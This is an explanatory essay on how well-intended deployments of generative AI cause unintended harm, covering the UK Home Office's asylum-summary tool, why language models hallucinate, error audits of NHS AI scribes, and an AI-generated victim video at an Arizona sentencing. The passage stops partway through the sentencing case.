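# When Well-Intended Uses of Generative AI Cause Harm, and How to Anticipate It Before Deployment

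## What it means for a well-intended use of generative AI to go wrong

Generative AI is software that produces new text, speech, images or data in response to a request. Organisations use it to summarise case files, draft medical notes, answer customers and tutor pupils. Their reasons are usually uncontroversial, but some of these uses have unintentionally harmed people.

A tool tested in the British asylum system shows how the benefit and the risk can fall on different people. Caseworkers at the Home Office, the interior ministry, read interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more. In 2024 the ministry began testing a tool that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to summarise each transcript. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the tool saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes per transcript,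 or 32% of their reading time. Technical specialists read every summary before the caseworkers did, and judged 9% of them inaccurate or incomplete. If a summary left out an arrest or a threat, it could matter a great deal to the person claiming asylum.

A use case is a specific task, setting and group of users for which someone deploys a generative system, such as summarising asylum interviews for the people who decide the claims. Using the same model to draft the ministry's press releases would be a different use case, with other ways to fail. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the system to use, here the Home Office. The developer is whoever built it, here OpenAI. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), by the campaign group Open Rights Group, identifies OpenAI's GPT-4o model as the basis of the tool. The cost bearer is whoever suffers the loss, or does the extra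 work, when an output is wrong. Here that is chiefly the claimant, but also any caseworker who has to correct a bad summary. The 23 minutes are a proxy measure, something easy to measure that stands in for the outcome that matters, which is presumably sound decisions reached sooner.

A simulated output is generated text, speech, images or data that stands in for something a person said, did or would say, without being a record of it. Johari (2026), writing for the Refugee Law Initiative, argues that even a summary counts, because the asylum tool reconstructs the applicant's account instead of retrieving it and doesn't show the caseworker where the reconstruction departs from the transcript.

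### Unintended, unanticipated, unforeseeable

"Unintended", "unanticipated" and "unforeseeable" have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. An unintended consequence is an effect that the people deploying a system did not aim at, whether or not they could have foreseen it. It is also unanticipated if they did not foresee it, and unforeseeable only if nobody in their position could have foreseen it with reasonable effort.

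The Home Office evaluation listed over-reliance on the tool and biased outcomes as possible unintended consequences, so if either now occurs, the ministry can hardly call it unanticipated. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Avoiding Harm in Technology Innovation* describes how Air Canada's customer-service chatbot misstated the airline's policy on bereavement fares. The airline refused to reimburse a customer who had relied on the chatbot's answer, and in 2024 the customer sued and won. Perhaps nobody at the airline had anticipated this, but they could have, since a chatbot that answers questions about fares can answer them wrongly. Unforeseeable harm is rarer than press statements after an incident suggest, although hindsight also makes harm look more predictable than it was.

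The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of why people fail to anticipate, in a 1936 paper titled *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. Merton was careful to add that an unanticipated consequence need not be a bad one. The paper names these causes:

1. Ignorance. People act on incomplete knowledge, often sensibly, because finding out more takes time and money. (A council puts a chatbot on its housing page before anyone has tested how it answers in Somali.)
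2. Error. Merton's main example is habit, the assumption that what worked before will work again. (A team that liked a model's summaries of business meetings gives it asylum interviews.)
3. The "imperious immediacy of interest". Someone wants the intended result so much that they leave other effects out of account. (A manager with a backlog counts the minutes saved and puts off asking what the summaries omit.)
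4. Basic values. A person feels bound to act and regards the consequences as beside the point. (A charity that believes no message should go unanswered lets a chatbot reply to people in crisis overnight.)
5. Self-defeating prediction. A public forecast changes the behaviour it was about. (An agency announces that staff will catch the tool's mistakes, and each member of staff assumes that a colleague is doing so.)

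Only ignorance can make a consequence unforeseeable, and only when the missing knowledge was unobtainable. In the other four cases, someone with the same information and a smaller stake in the project could usually have foreseen the problem. This is a reason to think that methods for anticipating harm can be useful.

### Why a false passage reads like a true one

Generative AI adds a difficulty of its own because its basic method of producing text does not include checking whether the text is true. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers train the model by adjusting it until it gives high probability to text that people wrote. They can also build a search or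 a checking step around this process.

A model can see millions of examples of the form an answer takes, but only one example of the fact itself, or none. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates, each in the correct format. Researchers call such a plausible falsehood a hallucination.

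The paper also proves that errors of this kind would arise even if the training text contained no falsehoods. The proof compares writing with an easier task, which is sorting plausible statements into valid ones and errors when the pile holds half of each. Any language model can act as the sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold, one divided by the number of possible errors. Write V for the set of valid statements, E for the set of plausible errors, and err_sort for the share of statements that the model sorts wrongly. Then the rate at which the model generates errors obeys

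$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and is normally small after the first stage of training. For birthdays the fraction is tiny, because each person has one true date and 364 false ones. A model that cannot tell the true date from the others must therefore generate a good many false ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, one should expect the model at that stage to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues stress that word-by-word generation is not to blame. The errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of language, whatever the architecture.

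A model could avoid a wrong answer by saying "I don't know", and later training can encourage that. But most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a developer who tunes a model for high scores rewards guessing. Recent models still guess. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five current open-weight models on questions that lacked a necessary piece of information. The models asked for clarification in about a third of cases. Otherwise they guessed, and their answers were less accurate than usual but no more hedged.

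Asking the model how sure it is may not help. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) tested four open model families and found that they reported the highest confidence on fabricated answers. Their reported confidence was worse than chance at separating true answers from false ones, scoring between 0.28 and 0.36 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points to evidence that larger models do have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, but a caseworker reading a summary sees only the text.

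Readers are not good at catching errors in AI answers. In the experiments of *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators caught fewer errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates hard exam problems with AI answers, half of which were deliberately wrong. The participants knew enough to follow the material but not enough to solve the problems. Those who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right ones and, judging from the paper's accuracy figures, about 53% of the wrong ones. Among those who also saw an explanation arguing for the answer, acceptance was 75% and about 58%. The increase for wrong answers is small for groups of 25 people, so the study is weak evidence that explanations mislead. It is better evidence that the task is hard, since accuracy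 ranged from 54% to 60% across the five groups and guessing at random would give 50%. The group that read arguments both for and against each answer accepted the fewest wrong ones, about 47%.

The text itself may contain some cues that an answer is hallucinated. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) perceived genuine answers as somewhat more confident than hallucinated ones. But a difference in tone is not a sound basis for an asylum decision, and a dependable check has to come from outside the text.

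### Three routes to harm

Researchers have developed detailed taxonomies of failure from reported incidents, but three broad categories are enough to show why checking for accuracy has limits.

In the simplest case, the output is wrong and somebody believes it. In October 2025, a safety group at Birmingham City Council barred fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee later investigated the decision. The police intelligence on the club mentioned an earlier match against West Ham that had never taken place, an error that a quick look at a fixture list would have exposed. According to a *Guardian* report in the AI Incident Database, the chief constable first told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from one person's Google search. He later apologised and said that it came from Microsoft Copilot,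 an AI assistant.

A well-intended use of generative AI can go wrong when people accept an output as evidence of something it cannot show. Suppose a polling firm prompts a model to answer a survey as a retired miner would. The answer may be coherent, well informed and free of factual mistakes, but it is still not a retired miner's opinion. The mistake is to infer what a person thinks from the output, and checking the output for errors does not correct it. People are more likely to make this mistake with simulated outputs than with other kinds, because simulated outputs take the form of the testimony or data they replace.

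Harm can also follow when the output is right but using it undermines the purpose it was meant to serve. A pupil who gets a correct worked solution on request may skip the effort the exercise was meant to require. *When Medical AI Works Well* (de Melo-Martín, 2026) makes a broader version of this argument about medicine, mostly about predictive systems. An accurate risk score can turn a healthy person into a patient-in-waiting, with more tests and appointments. Doctors also have to justify disagreeing with an accurate system, but not agreeing with it. De Melo-Martín does not measure these effects and concedes that earlier warning will sometimes save lives. The argument does show that improving a system's accuracy can make this kind of harm worse, since people rely most on tools that are usually right.

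A single use case can be open to all three. An asylum summary might contain a mistake that the caseworker believes. The caseworker might mistake an inconsistency in the summary for one in the claimant's testimony. Or a long run of good summaries might lead the caseworker to stop reading transcripts closely. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

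### Collingridge's dilemma

If so much of this is foreseeable, why don't deployers wait until they understand a system? The British historian of science David Collingridge gave the standard answer in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma and Technological Determinism* (2018): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, he continued, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. He gave the example of the car, whose design was still easy to change in 1908, when nobody could have predicted smog or leaded petrol. By the time the damage was obvious decades later, whole economies depended on driving.

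*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues from the record of environmental and safety regulation that the dilemma is real but far from absolute. If it were absolute, anticipating harm would be pointless. New technologies often cause harm through familiar mechanisms, and regulators have managed those risks fairly well. They have done worse where the risk depends on how people respond to an innovation, or where its capabilities are diffuse and hard to define.

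Generative AI doesn't fit neatly on either side of that division. Its capabilities are about as diffuse as any technology's, and much of the harm depends on how readers behave. But the mechanisms in a given use case are often old ones, such as a summary that leaves something out or a target that displaces the goal. A deployer also faces a smaller problem than the one Collingridge had in mind. Nobody can foresee what language models will do to society, but a ministry can find out what one tool does in two offices and easily drop it if the results are bad. It can only do this while the tool's use is still limited. In the first phase of the Home Office pilot, 60 caseworkers had the summarisation tool, but according to the Open Rights Group, all asylum caseworkers have had it since April 2026.

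### Five questions to ask of any use case

The same five questions can show what a deployer knew and what it could have found out while changes were still easy to make. The answers for the asylum tool are an example.

1. What benefit did the deployer intend, and for whom? The Home Office wanted to lighten and speed up its caseworkers' reading. Claimants gain if the saved time shortens the queue, but the evaluation gives no figure for waiting times.

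2. What did the deployer measure as success? It measured minutes per transcript, and it also reviewed a sample of decisions, whose quality was similar with and without the tool. But the specialists had already removed the faulty summaries, so neither result shows what happens when a caseworker meets one.

3. Who relied on the output, and could they check it? In a written answer to Parliament, the minister Alex Norris (2026) said that caseworkers cannot use the tool to decide a claim and that it is only an aid. They do have the transcript. In the pilot, though, the summaries gave no references to it, because the designers wanted to keep the trial technically simple, and some caseworkers said that this left them with little time saved.

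4. Who bore the cost when it was wrong? Claimants carry most of the risk and are badly placed to notice it. As Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out, they may correct the record of their interview but never see the summary. How often a bad summary has changed a decision is unknown. The pilot's reviewers traced no faulty decision to the tool.

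5. Which check before launch would have shown the problem? The ministry could have given caseworkers mock files with the faulty summaries left in, and counted how many they caught. The pilot instead asked caseworkers whether the tool had influenced them, and the 11 people interviewed after its second phase are poor witnesses to their own automation bias. Illingworth reports that the Home Office has since checked 203 summaries and failed 45 of them, or 22%. That may not be comparable with the pilot's 9%, because the ministry has not published its marking form. The Open Rights Group puts the share of summaries that experts checked between April and July 2026 at 0.3%.

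## AI scribes that write medical notes

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Paul Lukac of UCLA Health, quoted in 24x7's *Evidence grows AI scribe accuracy concerns remain*, says doctors often spend two hours on paperwork for every hour of patient care, which helps explain the appeal of scribes. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the National Health Service (NHS) in England already uses 27 different scribes.

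As with the Home Office's asylum summaries, the safeguard is that a professional reads the text before acting on it. This should work better in a clinic, because the doctor was in the room and can compare the draft with what happened.

### From the consultation to the signed note

Room noise and the position of the microphone affect how much of the conversation an AI scribe picks up. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) notes that studies of scribes rarely report either. When speech is inaudible, the note can contain a wrong word instead of a gap. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a recording in which the patient's name was inaudible, and the note called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

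Speech-recognition software turns the sound into a transcript. It can easily confuse drug names, and in one of Fox and colleagues' cases it changed the skin cream Cetraben to cetirizine, an oral antihistamine. It can also attribute a sentence to the wrong speaker, according to *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how scribes work. Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, reports in *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) that patients with a regional accent, a speech difference or English as a second language worry that scribes will serve them worse.

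Next, a language model rewrites the transcript as a note, typically under headings such as history, examination and plan. This takes more judgement than transcription because the model has to select what matters, put conversation into clinical language and put each fact under the right heading. It can leave something out, add something nobody said, or change the status of a fact. Fox and colleagues found a note that recorded an ECG (a heart tracing) as done when the patient still had to book it with reception. In another consultation, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included the resulting advice without the diagnosis.

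Then the doctor reads the draft and signs it. A mistake from an earlier stage is now hard to see because the model has written it into a fluent sentence. In a list of medicines, for example, "Cetirizine" looks as plausible as "Cetraben". *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) points out that small errors can compound across a patient's record, because staff copy and code signed notes and other AI tools summarise them.

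### Less paperwork and less burnout

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few randomised trials of AI scribes. The trial assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival product called Nabla, or their usual way of working. It lasted two months and covered about 72,000 visits. The main outcome was the time physicians spent writing notes. Relative to the control group, writing time fell by 9.5% with Nabla (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%) and by 1.7% with DAX, though the DAX result was statistically indistinguishable from no change.

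The physicians used DAX in only 33.5% of 24,696 visits and Nabla in only 29.5% of 23,653. The saving in a visit with a scribe may therefore be larger than the average across all visits, although physicians may also have picked the visits that suited the tool.

Both groups reported less strain. On a survey of burnout, stress and working conditions that runs from 10 to 50, scores improved by 2.8 points with DAX and 2.7 with Nabla compared with the control group. On a work-exhaustion scale from 0 to 4, scores fell by 0.32 and 0.23, though the interval for Nabla just includes zero. Physicians know whether they have a scribe, so some of the improvement could come from expecting relief. Lukac and colleagues want larger trials to confirm the improvement.

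The trial's evidence on accuracy also came from surveys. Physicians reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", with average answers of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. There was one mild adverse event. Nobody audited the notes, and the surveys could not capture errors that physicians didn't notice.

Other studies point the same way on time and burnout, with similarly modest savings:

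- In a second randomised trial, described in Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, documentation fell by 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes, and work exhaustion fell too.
- A multi-site study found a saving of 16 minutes of documentation a day, or 10%, according to TUN's *AI Scribes Ease Doctors’ Paperwork, Modestly Cut EHR Time*. Clinicians also fitted in about half an extra visit a week.
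- *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* compared clinicians before and after 30 days with a scribe. The share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

The meta-analysis *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* rates the certainty of evidence that AI scribes save time as low. Its pooled estimate is a reduction in documentation time, but the interval around it includes a moderate increase.

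It is also unclear whether the time saved on documentation shortens appointments. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Tan and Heng (2026) had observers time nine clinicians in Singapore over 169 consultations. With the scribe, documentation dropped from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation, and the share of the consultation clinicians spent looking at the patient rose from 70% to 77%. The total time per patient did not change significantly. However, Hassey and Gooch (2026) report in *The Silent Consultation, Where’s Wally? & Nobody's Story* that the NHS's own evaluation, which covered more than 17,000 encounters, found appointments were 8.2% shorter.

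It is a real benefit if doctors are less exhausted and look at their patients. But minutes saved are only an indirect measure of whether patients get better care. Healthwatch quotes the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, as finding "very little understanding of the outcomes (what those minutes enable)".

A scoping review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, which Yesil summarised in November 2026, covered 52 studies published since 2023, only four of them randomised trials. Clinicians consistently reported high satisfaction. Few researchers had audited the notes, and those who did found substantial error rates, with recurring omissions. Almost none had graded the harm from errors in routine use. Yesil concludes that health systems measure satisfaction and ignore safety. That is a fair description of the published research, but the review can't show that it is true of health systems, since a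 hospital may audit its notes without publishing the results.

### What three scribes got wrong

Fox and colleagues audited the notes that three commercial products (Scribes A, B and C) wrote for the same 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were recordings of UK clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated US outpatient visits, and 40 were scenarios that Fox's team wrote. Scribes B and C received audio. Scribe A received transcripts and wrote two notes for each, in different formats. This gave 565 notes in total.

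Language models did most of the checking. One model went through every note twelve times, looking for a particular kind of error on each of eleven passes and for any other errors on the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. Two models from different developers then compared each of these with the full note and transcript, and were instructed to reject it if they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements. 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%) contained at least one of the 618 candidates that remained.

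Different passes could find the same mistake, so Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 verified failures represent about 265 distinct errors. The grading put 476 of the 618 in the category that could plausibly change treatment or safety. In small samples, a physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 verified failures, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12.

None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which in many hospitals would have supplied the patient's name, sex and the date. Excluding errors in those details lowers the share of faulty notes from 31.3% to 24.8%. The rate also varied with the material, from 13.5% on ten of the team's own scenarios to 43.4% on the UK recordings, so the overall rate applies to this mix of material, not to clinics in general. Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools, so they benefit from a finding that scribes need evaluating. They have released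 their prompts and verdicts, so others can repeat the work.

The largest group of failures concerned allergies and medicines. A doctor prescribed up to two 500mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note recorded half that dose. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor relying on that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

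Two of the three products also recorded physical examinations in their notes on telephone calls. In one call the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The resulting note still had a physical-examination section describing the rash. The description presumably came from the patient, but the note presented it as the clinician's observation. A doctor reading the note later would give more weight to a colleague's observation than to a patient's description over the phone, and could not tell from the note which it was. The likely cause is that ordinary notes have an examination section and the model has learnt to fill it. Fox and colleagues traced 42 verified failures of this type to ten consultations, and estimate that they amount to about 13 distinct errors.

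In a stranger case, a clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and immediately took it back: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Two products recorded the spica as given, one with the words "Thumb spica applied". A check that looked only for invented words would miss this error, because the clinician did say "thumb spica". The case comes from a single consultation, so it shows that scribes can record a withdrawn remark as a decision, but not how often they do.

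### How one instruction changed the error rate

How many errors a scribe makes depends on what the reviewer counts as an error. To measure this effect, Fox and colleagues had the stricter of their two reviewing models rejudge 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes. They kept the model, evidence and settings the same but told the model to uphold anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The share of candidates that the model upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

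| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter model | Reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Gentler model | Reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle splits | Reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Stricter model | Keep if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same 115 notes therefore look mostly sound under the strict instruction and almost all faulty under the lenient one, and neither figure is the true error rate. Under the strict instruction, the models discard real errors. When the two clinicians reviewed 13 important candidate errors that the models had rejected, they judged all 13 genuine. Under the lenient instruction, the models also keep points of documentation style that would never affect a patient.

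Any quoted error rate also depends on what the reviewers had to look for and when they could let something pass. Without knowing both, a hospital learns little from a vendor's claim of errors in 5% of notes. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor's figure of 90.2% for information captured, which counted missing information as a defect only if it was major or critical. Comparisons between products also vary with the instructions given to reviewers. Under the strict instruction, the share of candidates upheld for the worst scribe was 4.5 times the share for the best. Under the lenient one, it was 1.2 times, and Scribes B and C swapped ranks.

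The choice of standard affects which kind of error seems most common. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in earlier audits by human reviewers, but 23.1% in Fox and colleagues' count. Their models upheld 24.6% of the suspected fabrications and 6.1% of the suspected omissions, probably because a fabrication is easier to prove. A reviewer can search the transcript for an invented fact, but has to judge whether a missing one belonged in the note. The models also rejected some suspected omissions because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, where a busy reader might not find it.

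A rate per sentence, such as the 1.47% of sentences with hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues found, also cannot be compared directly with a rate per note. Results are closer when the units match. Taylor and colleagues (2026) had physicians assess 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and found omissions in 18%, while Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes.

### Are human notes any better?

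Doctors make mistakes in their notes too, but Fox and colleagues had no human-written notes for comparison. Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave five standardised primary-care cases to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. The raters used a scale with ten domains of quality, as EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* reports, and the human notes scored higher on all ten.

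The scale may be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study of emergency-department notes in which two ratings of the same note on the scale's original version barely correlated (0.07, where 1 would be perfect). Random noise tends to hide a difference more than create one, however, so a consistent advantage for the human notes is still some evidence that they are better. A bigger doubt is whether people writing up five test cases produce notes like those of a doctor at the end of a full clinic.

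Palm and colleagues (2025), who have ties to the vendor whose scribe they tested, compared AI notes with physicians' notes on the same encounters. Raters found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. The finding that the AI notes did worse is more credible because a vendor has little reason to exaggerate its own product's errors. But the raters answered a single yes-or-no question for each note, so the result does not show which group's errors were more dangerous. The 20% rate for physicians suggests either that they often record things that did not happen or that the question was strict.

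The case for AI scribes is stronger when they are compared with existing medical notes, which also contain mistakes. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners (GPs), cites earlier US research in which one in five patients who read their notes reported a mistake, and 40% of those patients called it serious. The GPs rated most scribe errors insignificant to moderate, though they could only rate the errors they had caught. The survey concludes that scribes may cause fewer errors than current practice does, but notes that nobody has shown this directly.

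### What the signature catches

Hospitals justify the use of scribes partly on the ground that a clinician reviews every draft. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary from the field of human factors, identifies this as one of two reassuring assumptions behind the technology and disputes it. (The other is that software can cleanly take over the work of documentation.)

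A direct test of whether clinicians catch the scribes' errors would be to leave known errors in the drafts and count how many they correct. The Home Office could have run the same test with its caseworkers. Fox and colleagues measured only what the scribes wrote, not what doctors would have caught, and they name a study of this kind as the obvious next step.

Their paper cites a suggestive result from Bergman and colleagues (2026), who all work for the vendor they evaluated. Clinicians reading AI notes unaided found errors in 6.2% of them, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians missed about three-quarters of the faulty notes if the automated reviewer was right, and fewer if it was too strict. In related work, ten clinicians who judged whether flagged errors were genuine scored 0.24 for agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a second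 human opinion may not settle whether an error is real.

Doctors catch some errors. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of generative AI in hospital paperwork, reports that physicians in the pilot of 356 notes changed a median of 9% of the text. They found hallucinations in 11.5% of notes and errors that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected in 5.3%. But these physicians had agreed to evaluate their notes, and probably read them more carefully than doctors do between appointments.

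Omissions are the hardest errors to catch by reading the draft, because the doctor has to remember what is missing. Hassey and Gooch worry that scribes take away moments in which clinical thinking happens, and Gooch has stopped using one. If writing the note helps a doctor think a case through, a doctor who no longer writes it may also remember the case less well when checking the draft. Nobody seems to have measured this, and a doctor who types less could just as well listen better and remember more.

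Automation bias adds to the difficulty. Participants at a workshop run by the UK's medicines regulator warned that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable. A better scribe can then make fewer errors in its drafts while clinicians miss a larger share of them. The drafts may also be getting longer. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) describes a study in which scribes saved a modest amount of time and produced longer notes. Clinicians who spend less time on more text have less attention to give each sentence.

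A hospital also cannot simply hand the checking to another model. In a companion study, Fox and colleagues tested models as judges of clinical notes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 at recognising notes with added or altered content, and 0.50 to 0.63 at recognising notes with something missing. Making a model list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note helped somewhat with detecting omissions. One version of this method caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones, while another caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%.

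For now, a doctor with limited time can at least read the note selectively. Fox and colleagues suggest checking allergies and doses, any recorded examination that could not have taken place, the patient's identity, the diagnosis the doctor gave aloud, and plans recorded as already carried out.

### Errors that patients found

On 31 August 2026 the press reported a warning from Healthwatch England that scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. In one case a patient was told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. The test result had been "null demyelination", and the scribe had dropped the first word. Stanciuc describes other errors. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. Another left out a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. A third recorded that a doctor had advised a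 patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

In several cases that Healthwatch collected, patients noticed errors that the professional had missed. One patient, who worked in healthcare, spotted a false diagnosis in a summary and had to ask for a correction. Such cases prove that some errors survive review, but they can't show how often, because Healthwatch received 44 accounts, all from people who chose to respond. Healthwatch accepts that scribes may turn out to make fewer errors than clinicians do. Patients can catch only the errors they see and understand, and someone without medical training might have believed the false diagnosis.

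Many patients may not know whether an AI scribe was used in their appointment. Healthwatch commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults, of whom 2,795 had had an appointment in the past year. Nearly 90% of those 2,795 were unaware of any scribe, either because the clinician did not use one or because nobody mentioned it.

A scribe can affect a consultation even when its note is accurate. In the same poll, 48% of people said they would be comfortable with one at a routine health check, but only 28% when discussing mental health and 23% when discussing domestic abuse. One patient who learnt about the scribe afterwards told Healthwatch they would have shared less had they known. If patients hold back, the most important fact may never come up in the consultation, so the note will lack it.

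### The regulator's position

In Great Britain, most scribes do not count as medical devices. On 29 July 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set out its view in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*. Classification depends on what the manufacturer intends the product to do. A scribe that only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review has an administrative purpose and is not a device. The same applies to one that drafts a discharge letter or suggests codes for conditions the speakers named. A product is a device if it suggests diagnoses, or if it files its own notes and orders tests without a clinician's review. An ordinary summarising scribe also becomes a device if its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

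Whether the device rules cover a scribe depends on its purpose, not its error rate. There is some logic to excluding a tool that only summarises, since a faithful summary adds no medical judgement of its own. But the MHRA states that unintended outputs, including hallucinations, do not in themselves give a product a new purpose. A scribe that records an examination nobody performed can therefore remain outside the rules, and the clinician's review has to make up for the lack of pre-sale scrutiny.

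The guidance loosened a requirement for suppliers, who previously had to register a scribe as a Class I device, the lowest-risk class, to join the NHS's list of suppliers, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that the ruling dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who object that it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

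Much of the duty to check now falls on the organisation deploying the scribe. NHS England tells adopters to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions and to keep auditing their own notes, but, as Fox and colleagues point out, it does not supply a standard for calculating that rate. Official approval does not guarantee accuracy. Ontario's auditor general found that scribes recommended by the provincial government regularly produced incorrect, incomplete or invented information, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). The auditor based this finding on a review of tests that used only two simulated consultations.

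The *Lancet Digital Health* review proposes a checklist, REDI-ADS, that would require technical tests and an explicit classification of errors before deployment, then evidence of safe use in the clinic and long-term monitoring. The work before deployment need not be expensive. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on model calls to check all 565 notes, and most of the delay came from playing recordings to the scribes in real time. A hospital could run the same recordings through a product before buying it.

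## An AI video of a dead victim at a criminal sentencing

In May 2025, a judge in Arizona watched a video in which an AI likeness of Christopher Pelkey, who was dead, addressed the man who shot him. Pelkey's family had made the video. Nobody could ask Pelkey whether it represented him accurately, as a doctor can ask a patient about a scribe's draft. The software worked as the family intended, and a person wrote every word of the script, but the state's Court of Appeals threw out the sentence because of the video.

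### From the shooting to the sentence

On 13 November 2021 Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, was waiting at a red light in Chandler, Arizona, when another driver, Gabriel Horcasitas, honked at him. According to court records cited by Newsday, Pelkey got out of his truck and walked towards Horcasitas's car, and Horcasitas shot him. A jury found Horcasitas guilty in 2023, but the verdicts were overturned because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. In March 2025 a second jury rejected Horcasitas's claim of self-defence and convicted him of manslaughter.

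Before passing sentence, American judges hear victim impact statements, in which victims or their relatives describe how the crime has affected them. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, gathered statements from family and friends. Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* reports that nearly 50 people wrote one and ten spoke in court. Wales struggled to decide what to say herself, and then thought of making a video in which her brother would appear to give his own statement. She wrote the script, and her husband, a technology entrepreneur who had used generative AI to animate photographs and copy voices, produced the video.

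Hardly anyone had time to consider whether a court should see the video. Wales told the family's lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, about it the night before the hearing. OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025) reports that Gattuso hesitated because she had never heard of such a video in an Arizona court, but changed her mind after watching it. Wales says in KYMA's *Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case* (2026) that the judge first saw the video in the courtroom. The defence had no notice of it either, according to the legal commentary site Balls & Strikes.

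The video played on 1 May 2025, after the relatives and friends had spoken. The likeness first said it was a "version" of Pelkey "recreated through AI" from his picture and voice profile. The rest of the video included some real footage of Pelkey. The likeness called the video "a true representation" of who he had been, told Horcasitas that in another life they probably could have been friends, and said, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives."

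Judge Todd Lang said, "I loved that AI," and added that the message felt genuine and that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" fitted the man the other speakers had described. Before imposing the maximum sentence, he also remarked, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence."

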